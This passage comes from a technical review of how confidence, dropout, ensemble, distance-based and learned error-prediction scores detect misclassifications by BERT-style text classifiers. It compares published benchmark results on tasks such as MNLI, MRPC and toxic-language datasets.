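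Suppose an insurer's classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary accepted messages and 90% of accepted messages about drones. When the insurer chooses its threshold, messages about drones make up 1% of accepted messages, so the overall error rate is 1.9% and the threshold passes a test that allows at most 3%. Then drones become popular, and messages about them rise to 10% of accepted messages. The error rate is now 9.9%, although the classifier, the threshold and each message's score have not changed. Coverage may hardly change either, because the classifier is confident on messages about drones.

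The corrections for estimated shares have the same problem. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their method can give misleading results if the texts change over time. A sample that experts labeled last year can't show how often the classifier misses this year's complaints.

The insurer could detect the problem quickly by auditing a random sample of newly accepted messages. In a sample of 100, it would find about ten errors. If the true error rate were 3%, fewer than one such audit in a thousand would find ten or more. The insurer could then choose a new threshold using recent messages, but it would have to repeat the audit regularly because the new guarantee would hold only until the messages changed again.

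## Other signals of uncertainty and how they are computed

A confidence threshold can't separate a wrong prediction from a right one with the same confidence. Separating them requires a score that ranks the texts differently. Researchers compute such scores from the rest of the softmax output, the outputs of other models, the distance between a text and the training texts, or examples of the classifier's past errors.

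### Other summaries of one softmax output

Softmax confidence uses only the highest of the K probabilities. The cheapest alternatives use more of them and need no further pass through the network. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the labels:

entropy = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

It is zero when one label has all the probability, and ln K when every label has the same share. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, proposed a score based on the sum of the squared probabilities:

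g = Σ_k p_k².

DOCTOR computes g, the probability that two labels drawn independently from the softmax output are the same, and rejects a prediction when (1 − g)/g exceeds a threshold.

With three or more labels, these scores can disagree about which text is more doubtful.

| Probabilities | Confidence | Margin | Entropy | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
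| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.38 |

Suppose a classifier gives its top label a probability of 50% on each of two texts. On the first text, a second label is close behind, and on the second, the remaining probability is split evenly among the other labels. The first text is more doubtful according to the margin, but the second is more doubtful according to entropy and DOCTOR's g. If the probabilities were exactly right, both predictions would have a 50% chance of being wrong, and ranking by softmax confidence would already be the best possible. The other measures can improve on it only where the probabilities are wrong in some regular way, for example if the classifier tends to overestimate the gap between the top label and a close second.

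With two labels, the margin, g and entropy all rank predictions from most to least certain in the same order as confidence does. At a confidence of c, the margin is 2c − 1 and g is c² + (1 − c)². Both rise as c rises, while entropy falls.

This makes some of DOCTOR's published results puzzling. Granese and colleagues also tested a variant that uses (1 − c)/c, which rescales softmax confidence without changing how it ranks predictions, so the two scores can't differ in how well they separate errors from right predictions. Yet on BERT's predictions for Amazon fashion reviews, the variant had to reject 26% of the right predictions to catch 95% of the errors, while softmax confidence had to reject 50%. On a collection of photographs, the variant did worse, with an AUROC of 68.5% compared with 93.8% for softmax confidence. A likely cause is that the evaluation tried a limited set of thresholds,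 which suited some scales better than others. The reported advantage on film reviews, a task with two labels, can't come from a better ranking either.

*The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared the margin with softmax confidence for two sizes of BERT, on MNLI and on a five-label dataset of film review sentences. The area under the risk-coverage curve differed by less than 1% between the two signals in every case.

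These summaries should detect texts that fall between labels, as softmax confidence does. They cannot detect an error if its softmax output looks like that of a correct prediction. For example, if a drone request and a hundred car insurance requests all get probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, they have the same margin, entropy and g.

### Disagreement between versions of one model

A classifier's confidence may depend on random factors in training, and comparing several versions of the model can reveal this. The two standard ways to get these versions are Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

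Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Dropout is normally off when the model is in use, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each text through the network T times, with different units switched off each time. A deep ensemble consists of T networks trained separately, each with its own random choices. In an ensemble of fine-tuned BERT models, the networks usually start from the same pretrained weights and differ in the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training texts.

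Either method gives T sets of probabilities for a text. If p_tk is the probability of label k in run t, the averaged probability is

p̄_k = (1/T) Σ_t p_tk,

and the largest p̄_k can replace softmax confidence. Two other scores measure how much the runs differ. One is the variance of the probability of the predicted label ŷ:

variance = (1/T) Σ_t (p_tŷ − p̄_ŷ)².

The other is mutual information, also called BALD, short for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". It is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate runs. With H for entropy,

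BALD = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t).

The table applies all three to two film reviews. It gives the probability of the label "positive" in four runs.

| Review | Four runs | Averaged probability | Variance | H(p̄) | Average H | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed review | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Review in unfamiliar slang | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

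The mixed review praises the acting and criticises the plot, so every run scores it as somewhat positive. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the text or its label and which more training data wouldn't remove. On the slang review, each run's confidence is fairly high, but one run predicts a different label from the others. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more examples of the slang could reduce it.

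Variance and BALD help find gaps of this kind, but they are incomplete as error scores. If the averaged probabilities are right, both reviews have a 30% chance of getting the wrong label, yet the mixed review has a variance and a BALD of zero. A system that ranked texts by either score would accept the mixed review among its safest cases. The averaged probability correctly ranks the two reviews equally here, but it doesn't indicate whether more training data would help.

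This may partly explain why Monte Carlo dropout did poorly in the experiments of Xin and colleagues, who used the variance over ten runs as the score. On MNLI, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 24% larger with this score than with softmax confidence for the smaller BERT, but almost the same for the larger BERT. The variance needed at least 20 runs to come close to softmax confidence on the three tasks they examined. It worked best when dropout removed only 1% of the units. The experiment doesn't show how well the averaged probability would have done.

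The main drawback of Monte Carlo dropout is that it is slow. When Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) tested a multilingual BERT in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, plain softmax took 1.6 seconds on one part of the data, and 20 dropout runs took 21.1 seconds. Dropout needs no extra training or storage, whereas an ensemble of five networks needs five times as much training, memory and computation for prediction.

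### Why models that share a shortcut agree

Disagreement reveals errors that vary from one version of the model to another. It can't reveal an error that every version makes.

Suppose five classifiers that choose between two labels are each wrong on 10% of texts. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on the same text only once in 100,000 texts. If half of each classifier's errors came from a shortcut that all five had learned, they would all be wrong together on at least 5% of texts, and nothing in their outputs would mark those texts as doubtful.

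Networks trained on MNLI can all learn the lexical overlap shortcut because the training pairs that fit it far outnumber those that break it. A new random seed changes the order of these pairs but not their proportions, so training still rewards every network for treating shared words as a sign of implication. Five networks might then give "implies" probabilities of 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 for "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", although the first sentence does not imply the second. The average is 0.95, the variance is 0.0002 and the BALD is about 0.002, and a pair with a real implication could easily produce the same values.

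Dropout has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because all its runs use the weights of a single trained network. If many units respond to shared words, removing a few at random still leaves enough to produce the wrong label.

### Choosing a second model

A second model of a different kind may have learned different shortcuts than the primary model did. It also adds a full model's running costs, so the choice of model matters. In *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, Kotte (2026) tested how to choose the second model for span taggers, which label words within a text, such as the time in "wake me at seven". The primary model's labels stay fixed, and the second model only helps decide which outputs to send to a person.

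The experiments used eight types of tagger, including XLM-R and several larger generative models, on three English datasets. Each tagger served as the primary model in turn, with eight possible partners, for a total of 576 pairings. A partner's benefit is the reduction in excess AURC compared with ranking by the primary model's own margin. Kotte compared rules for choosing the partner by how much of the best partner's benefit each rule lost.

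| Rule for choosing the partner | Benefit lost, three datasets | Benefit lost, fourth dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with another random seed | 54% | 41% |
| The highest F1 score | 31% | 26% |
| A random partner | 30% | 24% |
| The largest benefit on held-out texts | 18% | 13% |
| The highest accuracy on the primary model's errors | 18% | 11% |

A partner's usefulness depended on how often it was right where the primary model was wrong, and its overall quality predicted that usefulness no better than chance. A second seed did relatively poorly, which fits the argument about shared shortcuts, since another copy tends to repeat the same errors, but it still helped. When the primary was one of the generative models, a second seed reduced the excess AURC by 13.4%, compared with 16.3% for a partner of another type. The best method that took its second opinion from inside the primary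 network achieved 8.0%.

Kotte fixed the selection rule before choosing the fourth dataset, which makes that result more convincing than most. But the rule's advantage over the F1 score on that dataset was uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference in rank correlation included zero. On the first three datasets, the advantage came from primary models like XLM-R and from never choosing a second seed. The rule also needs about 100 labelled errors of the primary model. The experiments didn't cover whole-text classification, where the same reasoning should apply but the benefits may be larger or smaller.

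After the two models' probabilities are averaged, the averaged probability of the label in use minus that of its strongest rival is a better score than the margin between the two highest averages. Suppose the primary model gives a story probabilities of 0.55 for business and 0.45 for sport, while the partner gives 0.05 and 0.95. The averages are 0.30 and 0.70, so the averaged margin is 0.40. That is larger than the primary model's own margin of 0.10, so the story looks safer, even though the system will still label it business. The better score is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. Using it instead of the averaged margin improved 94% of the pairings. Passing on only the partner's labels, without the probabilities, cut the average benefit from 21.6% to 11.0%.

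Adding a large second model can make the system much slower. On one dataset, adding the generative model Gemma to XLM-R avoided 7.4 wrong outputs per 1,000 requests when the system accepted the most confident 80%, but cut processing speed to about a quarter. Adding a second XLM-R instead avoided 5.5 and kept 82% of the speed. On another dataset, where Gemma was the more accurate tagger, replacing XLM-R with Gemma avoided 12.2.

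### Distance from the training data

A classifier should be less reliable on a text unlike any it trained on, even if it gives one class a softmax probability near 1. Distance scores measure this difference by comparing the vector that the network computes for the text, usually just before the classification layer, with the vectors of the training texts.

The most common is the Mahalanobis distance. Let h be the vector of the new text, μ_c the mean vector of the training texts with label c, and S a covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the vectors vary around those means and how they vary together. The score is

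min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's vector is from the nearest label mean, dividing the squared difference in each direction by the variance of the training texts in that direction. Suppose vectors have only two entries, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. A text that differs from the mean by 2 in the first entry only scores 2²/4 = 1. A text that differs by 2 in the second entry only scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because training texts rarely differ that much in the second entry.

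Developers run the training texts through the network once to compute the means and the matrix. Each new text then requires one ordinary run and some matrix arithmetic. In Khallaf and Sharoff's tests this took 5.8 seconds, longer than plain softmax but less than 20 dropout runs.

The Mahalanobis distance treats the texts with each label as a single cloud around a mean. This can fail if a label covers several distinct subjects. For example, the texts labelled "sport" might include football reports in one region and chess reports in another, with the mean in the empty space between them. An unusual text that falls in that space would have a small distance.

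The local outlier factor avoids this assumption by comparing a text with its nearest neighbours among the training texts. The local density d(x) around a text x is roughly 1 divided by its average distance to those neighbours. If N(x) is the set of neighbours,

local outlier factor = (1/|N(x)|) Σ_{o in N(x)} d(o)/d(x).

A text scores about 1 if its region is as crowded as its neighbours' regions. If the neighbours are typically 1 unit from their own neighbours but the new text is 3 units from them, it scores about 3. The method has to keep the training vectors and search them for each new text. Khallaf and Sharoff report only 1.3 seconds for it, less than for softmax, so that figure presumably excludes the time the network takes to produce the vectors. They also tested isolation forests, which split the vectors repeatedly at random values and treat a text as unusual if a few splits separate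 it from the rest.

Distance scores should catch unfamiliar topics, genres and languages. They must miss three important kinds of error:

- **Ambiguous but familiar texts.** A mixed film review may closely resemble many training reviews, about half of them labelled positive and half negative.
- **Texts the network maps to the wrong place.** If a drone request gets the same vector as a car insurance request, its distance is the same too.
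- **Shortcut errors.** A sentence pair with swapped subject and object may lie deep among the pairs labelled "implies", so its distance from the nearest mean is small even though the label is wrong.

### Combining distance with confidence

Softmax confidence and distance have partly complementary weaknesses, so combining them may help. Because their scales differ, *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) replaces each score with its rank in a reference collection of texts, where a higher rank means more doubt. The method then treats texts in three ways.

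1. If the distance is below a limit and softmax confidence isn't especially low, the text is familiar and clear. Its score is its softmax rank among the familiar texts only.
2. If the distance is below the limit but softmax confidence is very low, the text is familiar and ambiguous. Its score is its softmax rank among all the texts.
3. If the distance is above the limit, the text is unfamiliar, and its score is (1 − α) × distance rank + α × softmax rank.

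Suppose the reference collection has 1,000 texts, of which 800 are familiar, and α is 0.3. A clear car insurance request that ranks 150th among the familiar texts scores 150. An ambiguous one that ranks 950th among all texts scores 950. A drone request has high softmax confidence, so its softmax rank is only 200, but its distance rank is 980. Its score is 0.7 × 980 + 0.3 × 200 = 746, so a reviewer would see it if the organisation checks roughly the most doubtful quarter of texts.

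Vazhentsev and colleagues keep some weight on softmax confidence for unfamiliar texts because a classifier can often generalise to them. The two limits and α need tuning on labelled held-out texts, and the best values depend on the task. If those texts include few unfamiliar cases, they provide little evidence about how much weight to give distance. Khallaf and Sharoff describe a simpler version that mixes the two ranks for every text.

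The combination takes little more computation than the distance alone. It can only catch errors that at least one of its parts can detect. A drone request with high confidence and a small distance would get a low score, as would a typical shortcut error.

### Learning to predict errors

All the scores described so far depend on an assumption about which texts the classifier is likely to get wrong. Developers can instead collect predictions that they know to be right or wrong and train a second, smaller model to distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

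*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) presents RED, a method that adjusts a classifier's softmax confidence using its past errors. For each known case, RED sets a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, then subtracts the softmax confidence c to get the residual. At a confidence of 0.95, the residual is 0.05 for a right prediction and −0.95 for a wrong one. For a new case, RED predicts the residual r̂ and uses c + r̂ as the score.

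The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value from known cases according to how similar they are to the new one. RED measures similarity in both the input features and the full softmax output, and adds the two. If k lists the similarities between the new case and the known ones, K holds those among the known cases, r lists their residuals and s² is a noise level,

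r̂ = kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ r.

Suppose the only known case is a drone request that the classifier labelled as car insurance with a confidence of 0.95. A new drone request, also scored 0.95, has a similarity of 0.8 to it. If the known case has a similarity of 1 to itself and the noise level is 0.25, the predicted residual is 0.8/1.25 × (−0.95) = −0.61, which lowers the new request's score from 0.95 to 0.34.

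When a case is unlike any known one, RED's correction is near zero, so RED falls back on softmax confidence. Qiu and Miikkulainen consider this a safety feature, but it also means that RED adds nothing to softmax confidence on a new kind of error. The fallback is only partial when the softmax output looks familiar, because RED adds the two similarities and one of them can stay high. The Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of its correction, which grows with distance from the known cases and can therefore serve as another sign of unfamiliar input.

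Qiu and Miikkulainen compared eight scores, including RED, on 125 mostly small datasets from a public repository. They ranked the scores by average precision, which is high when most of the cases with doubtful scores are errors. RED's average rank was 1.39, compared with 2.93 for softmax confidence. RED was significantly better than softmax confidence on 87 of 122 datasets and worse on none. Its advantage was significant on only 61 datasets when measured by AUROC.

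The gains were smaller for large image classifiers. On photographs in ten categories, RED raised the average precision of one network's error detection from 47.1% to 49.9%. Here every method received only the logits as input, so RED could improve the ranking but couldn't separate images with identical logits. The experiments did not include a fine-tuned text classifier, for which RED would need a numerical representation of the text, such as the classifier's final vector.

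RED can't learn to predict errors from data on which the classifier makes none. This matters for fine-tuned transformers, which may label nearly all their training texts correctly. Held-out texts are a better source of training data for RED. Including the classifier's own training texts could even make the error predictor less accurate, because predictions with confidence close to 1 are almost always correct on those texts.

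### Training a classifier to rank its own errors

Developers can also use errors during training, so that the classifier's ordinary softmax confidence ranks them better. Xin and colleagues add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss. It applies to each pair of training texts i and j where the classifier's error on i is larger than on j:

penalty = max(0, c_i − c_j)².

If a wrong prediction has a confidence of 0.97 and a right one has 0.85, the pair adds (0.97 − 0.85)² = 0.0144. If the wrong prediction has the lower confidence, the pair adds nothing. To save time, the method compares only texts in the same small training batch.

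One definition of error is based only on whether the current prediction is wrong. The other averages a text's errors since training began, so a text that was hard to learn still counts as difficult after the classifier gets it right. The second definition requires running all the training texts through the model ten extra times per epoch. Neither definition adds computation once the classifier is in use.

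The table gives the change in the area under the risk-coverage curve compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Task | Model | Current errors | Error history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | Smaller BERT | −8% | −10% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | Larger BERT | −24% | −10% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | Smaller BERT | −11% | +2% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | Larger BERT | −7% | −6% |
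| Inference (MNLI) | Smaller BERT | −7% | −5% |
| Inference (MNLI) | Larger BERT | −14% | −17% |

Xin and colleagues report an improvement of about 10%, but they chose the better version for each model and task using the same texts they used for evaluation. The improvement would probably be somewhat smaller if they had picked one version in advance. The largest gain comes from a test set of only about 400 sentence pairs. Accuracy barely changed, so most of the improvement must come from better ranking.

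The penalty also helped on texts with no correct label. The researchers removed the "neutral" pairs from MNLI's training data but kept them in the test data, so every prediction on them was wrong. For the larger BERT, penalising current errors reduced the area under the curve by 21%. These neutral pairs resemble the remaining training pairs in style and subject, so the result is weak evidence of how the penalty would perform on texts less like the training data.

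*GCUL* (2026) describes a classifier of emotions in short texts that has an extra class for uncertain cases. During training, the method groups similar texts and uses the groups to model ambiguous texts explicitly.

### Following a prediction through the layers

A network can reach two predictions differently yet give them the same final confidence. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog et al., 2026) uses those differences to predict errors. It studies nine generative language models answering four-option multiple-choice questions, a task close to classification because softmax gives each option a probability.

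In each layer of a transformer, a component called the MLP adds a vector to a running total. If m_l is the vector from layer l, the sums m_1, m_1 + m_2 and so on trace a path from the first layer to the last. Eusebi and colleagues describe the path with eleven measurements per layer, two of which are numerically identical. They include the relative size of each step, the angle between successive steps and how closely each step points towards the end of the path. Another is the straightness of the path so far:

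straightness at layer l = ‖m_1 + … + m_l‖ / (‖m_1‖ + … + ‖m_l‖).

Steps of length 3 and 4 give 7/7 = 1 in the same direction, 5/7 ≈ 0.71 at right angles, and 1/7 ≈ 0.14 in opposite directions.

A logistic regression then predicts whether the answer is wrong. Its inputs are the measurements and each measurement multiplied by the softmax confidence, so a sharp turn can count for more when the model is confident. The measurements come from the run that produces the answer, and computing them adds almost no time. But the method needs access to the model's internals, which many commercial services don't provide.

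The method had a lower AURC than softmax confidence in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where softmax confidence did worst. On general knowledge questions, it reduced the AURC of the smallest Llama model from 0.505 to 0.287. On a reading comprehension dataset where softmax confidence already worked well, AURC fell by no more than 0.01 for any model and rose slightly for three.

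The comparison gives the new method an advantage because, unlike softmax confidence, it was trained on labelled errors. The error predictor was fitted and tuned on 80% of each dataset's 10,000 questions. A more ordinary predictor, trained on the same questions but with the model's full internal vectors as input, did better on 21 of the 45 combinations. On one summarisation task, it reduced the AURC of a Llama model from 0.422 to 0.130, while the path measurements reduced it to 0.211. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on errors, regardless of how the predictor represents the network's internal state.

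One advantage of the path measurements is that people can interpret them. On the summarisation task, one model's errors tended to involve a large late step that broke with the running total. On reading comprehension, they involved sideways drift in the middle layers. These patterns differ between tasks, which limits how far a predictor can transfer. When Eusebi and colleagues trained a predictor on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, it beat softmax confidence in only some cases.

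### The limits of learning from errors

An error predictor can catch shortcut errors, which most other scores miss, if its training examples include them. If enough labelled pairs have swapped subjects and objects, the predictor can learn that a confident "implies" is often wrong for such pairs. Developers could also add the same examples to the classifier's training data. This corrects the label instead of only flagging it, as McCoy and colleagues showed when they added pairs from their templates. A separate predictor makes more sense when developers can't retrain the classifier, or when they can tell that its label is unreliable but not which label is right.

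An accurate classifier makes few errors, which leaves few examples for training a predictor of those errors. If a classifier is wrong on 3% of texts, finding 100 errors by random sampling takes about 3,300 labelled texts. If only a fifth of those errors are confident, the predictor gets 20 examples of the kind that matters most. If drone requests make up one text in a thousand, the sample contains about three of them.

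Taking errors from a human review queue takes less work but leaves out the confident ones, so a predictor trained on the queue would have to extrapolate from doubtful cases to confident ones. Searching for confident errors supplies more useful examples, but it distorts their frequency, so the predictor's output wouldn't be a realistic probability without a correction based on a random sample.

Many apparent errors among the most confident predictions are annotators' mistakes in the reference labels. A predictor trained on them may learn to flag texts that annotators find confusing, even when the classifier labels them correctly. Training examples can also become outdated. If an insurer's customers start asking about drones after the predictor is trained, its training data contains no evidence that those requests are risky. The predictor may even raise their scores if they resemble car insurance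 requests that the classifier labelled correctly.

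## How the signals compare with softmax confidence in tests

In most tests of BERT on text like the training data, no signal beat softmax confidence by much. In the broadest comparison, averaging many dropout runs reduced selective risk by about a tenth but took many times as much computation. Gains can be much larger with small training sets or texts from a new source, but a score that improves on softmax confidence in one dataset often does worse than it in another.

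### Small gains on familiar text

In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) fine-tuned BERT and tested it on 17 datasets. They compared softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, label smoothing and several error predictors. The best error predictor was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. Its inputs were the lengths of the two sentences, the softmax probabilities and the predicted label. The table gives the AURC, as a percentage, on text like the training data.

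| Training data | Softmax confidence | Dropout, 30 runs | Label smoothing | Error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 6.13 | 5.35 | 6.08 | 6.17 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 2.78 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 2.57 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 5.47 | 4.92 | 5.18 | 5.16 |
| Inference in dialogue (DNLI) | 7.36 | 6.69 | 5.13 | 3.88 |

Dropout lowered the AURC by 9% to 13% in every row, which means two to eight fewer wrong labels per 1,000 accepted, averaged over all coverages. Some of the gain may come from better labels rather than better ranking, because averaging 30 runs can also change the predicted label. The paper's text gives a smaller average gain on inference, 0.28 percentage points, but that figure matches a version with ten runs. With 30 runs, the gain was 0.51 percentage points.

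Label smoothing barely changed the AURC on the first four datasets. It had a larger effect on image classifiers, where it did the most damage to the ranking.

The one large gain in the table, on DNLI, arose because BERT's accuracy varied with the label it predicted. BERT was right on 94% of the pairs it labelled as implications and 91% of those it labelled as contradictions, but only 76% of those it labelled neutral. The random forest could learn from held-out pairs to give lower confidence to neutral predictions, which nearly halved the AURC. Developers can check for this pattern by measuring accuracy separately for each predicted label.

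Varshney and colleagues trained a second BERT to predict errors from the full text, but the extra information did not improve error prediction. The AURC, where lower is better, at least doubled on every dataset except DNLI. They suggest that right and wrong predictions often have similar text representations, which makes errors hard to learn from the text directly.

### Sentence difficulty in five languages

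Khallaf and Sharoff tested more kinds of signal on a harder task. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on about 6,200 short texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian to classify each as simple or complex. Simple texts were readable at level B1 or below on the European scale for language learners, and complex texts were at level C1 or C2. They trained and tested the classifier on five different splits of the data.

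Rejecting the 10% of texts with the lowest softmax confidence raised the macro F1 score, which gives both labels equal weight, from 0.81 to 0.85. The table gives the gain for each language in percentage points.

| Score | Arabic | English | French | Hindi | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Dropout, averaged probability | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
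| Dropout, variance | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Distance combined with softmax | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Four of the six scores are practically tied on average. The gains often varied by more than a point between splits, so the small differences among those four mean little. Dropout took about 13 times as long as softmax confidence and gave no extra benefit on average, although it looked better in Hindi.

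Rejecting low-confidence texts is useful but leaves most of the errors. The classifier was wrong on about 182 of every 1,000 texts. Rejecting the 100 texts with the lowest confidence removed about 41 of those errors, compared with 18 for rejecting 100 at random, and left 141 errors among the 900 accepted texts.

When Khallaf and Sharoff rejected 1% of predictions, 58% of the rejected predictions were wrong. In one passage they overstate this by writing that the rejection captures 58% of errors, which is impossible because 1% of the texts can contain at most 5.5% of the errors.

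### What extra runs cost

Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, tested whether dropout is worth the extra computing time. They used five datasets of news posts, reviews and Wikipedia sentences, and removed the most uncertain 10% to 40% of predictions. Softmax was about ten times faster. They concluded that dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates, but softmax was competitive and sometimes better.

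The comparison repeated only the last part of the network for dropout, which made dropout faster than if the whole network had been repeated. The BERT model was also unusual because it passed BERT's word vectors to a convolutional network instead of fine-tuning BERT itself as the classifier.

Holm and colleagues used 50 dropout runs, which may have been more than they needed. On newsgroup posts, the F1 score rose from 0.821 with one run to 0.862 with ten, and was no higher with 50, 100 or 1,000.

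*MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports on problems with medical devices, also found that fine-tuned classifiers were the most reliable choice for deciding which cases to pass to a person, though they still had substantial room for improvement.

### Larger gains with small training sets

The best evidence against relying on softmax confidence for familiar text comes from tests on newer models related to BERT. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned ELECTRA and DeBERTa on three tasks with two labels each. They trained each model six times with different random seeds. Their measure sums the selective risk over every possible number of accepted texts instead of averaging it, so its values can be compared only within the same test set.

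| Task | Model | Softmax confidence | Dropout average | Five-model ensemble | Adjusted Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | ELECTRA | 22.3 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | DeBERTa | 19.4 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | ELECTRA | 17.9 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | DeBERTa | 17.8 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
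| Grammar (CoLA) | ELECTRA | 49.5 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 40.1 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | DeBERTa | 64.1 | 55.2 | 58.0 | 52.5 |

The adjusted distance limits how far one layer of the network can stretch the vectors, so distances between them stay meaningful. It reduced the area by 18% to 40% and needed only one run of the network per text. For ELECTRA on MRPC, the average selective risk fell from about 5.5% to 3.3%.

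These gains are much larger than those Varshney and colleagues found, even for dropout on the same paraphrase task. One likely reason is random variation between training runs. The training sets had only 3,700 to 8,600 texts, because the researchers kept 10% of the film review sentences. With ELECTRA on MRPC, the softmax result had a standard deviation of 8.1 between seeds, compared with 2.1 for dropout. Much of the average gain may therefore come from a few runs in which softmax confidence ranked errors unusually badly. An organisation that trains one classifier can't know in advance whether it will get such a run, but it can check the ranking on labelled texts and retrain if necessary.

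The practical difference between the signals and softmax confidence looks smaller when people review a fixed share of cases, for example if experts correctly label the most doubtful 20%. Without review, ELECTRA classified 88.4% of the MRPC pairs correctly.

| How the system chooses the 20% | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 90.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 94.7% |
| Adjusted Mahalanobis distance | 95.2% |
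| Five-model ensemble | 95.6% |
| Dropout | 96.0% |

Softmax confidence alone achieves most of the possible improvement. Replacing it with dropout avoids another 13 errors per 1,000 pairs, which could justify the extra computation if mistakes are serious. The distance score had a wider lead over softmax with 40% of pairs reviewed, reaching 98.5% accuracy compared with 96.8%, which would roughly halve the remaining errors.

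The dropout result also includes the effect of a training penalty that Xin and colleagues proposed for wrong predictions with high confidence. The penalty improved the area for ordinary softmax confidence from 22.3 to 14.6 on MRPC, almost as good as dropout without the penalty, but worsened it from 49.5 to 57.0 on CoLA.

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports even larger gains. Its method had an average error-detection AUROC of 0.923 over six language models, compared with 0.760 for a score based on the models' logits. The paper also reports a roughly thirty-fold difference in excess AURC, but differences in accuracy may explain part of it.

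### Ambiguous texts

Distance scores are a poor choice when most errors come from familiar texts that fall between two labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this in their 2023 study of the hybrid score, using eight datasets, five of them about toxic or hateful language. The table gives the change in the area under the risk-coverage curve compared with softmax confidence, so negative numbers are improvements.

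| Dataset | Distance, BERT | Hybrid, BERT | Distance, ELECTRA | Hybrid, ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences (ParaDetox) | −52% | −56% | −56% | −59% |
| Machine-written hate speech (ToxiGen) | −2% | −3% | −7% | −10% |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | +29% | −3% | −10% | −15% |
| Offensive tweets | +4% | 0% | +3% | −1% |
| Implicit hate speech | −3% | −6% | +2% | +2% |
| Newsgroup posts | −6% | −12% | +1% | −12% |
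| Film reviews, five levels (SST-5) | −7% | −6% | +3% | −3% |
| Amazon reviews, one to five stars | +26% | 0% | +33% | +1% |

On the Amazon reviews, using the Mahalanobis distance instead of softmax confidence would raise BERT's average selective risk from 13.7% to 17.2%. The hybrid score avoids this increase by relying mostly on softmax, but it doesn't improve on softmax.

The improvement on ParaDetox is large in relative terms, but the classifiers were right on about 97% of held-out texts from that dataset, so there were few errors to remove. The 12% gain on newsgroup posts, which means five fewer wrong labels per 1,000 accepted, is more typical of what a user might notice.

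How a score compares with softmax confidence depends on the model as well as the dataset. On Jigsaw, the same distance score worsened the ranking for BERT but improved it for ELECTRA. Another score, based on the estimated density of training texts around a new text, tripled BERT's area on Jigsaw.

Ensembles were more dependable than the other signals. On the Amazon reviews and implicit hate speech datasets, only an ensemble clearly beat softmax confidence. The ensemble increased computing time by 400%, while the hybrid score increased it by less than 5%.

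### Texts from a new source

Changing the source of the texts can make any confidence score much less useful. Varshney and colleagues tested each classifier on other datasets for the same kind of task, and on adversarial datasets designed to make shortcuts fail. The adversarial datasets include HANS and PAWS. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. The table again gives the AURC as a percentage.

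| Training data | Softmax, new source | Dropout, new source | Error predictor, new source | Softmax, adversarial | Dropout, adversarial | Error predictor, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 31.7 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 60.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
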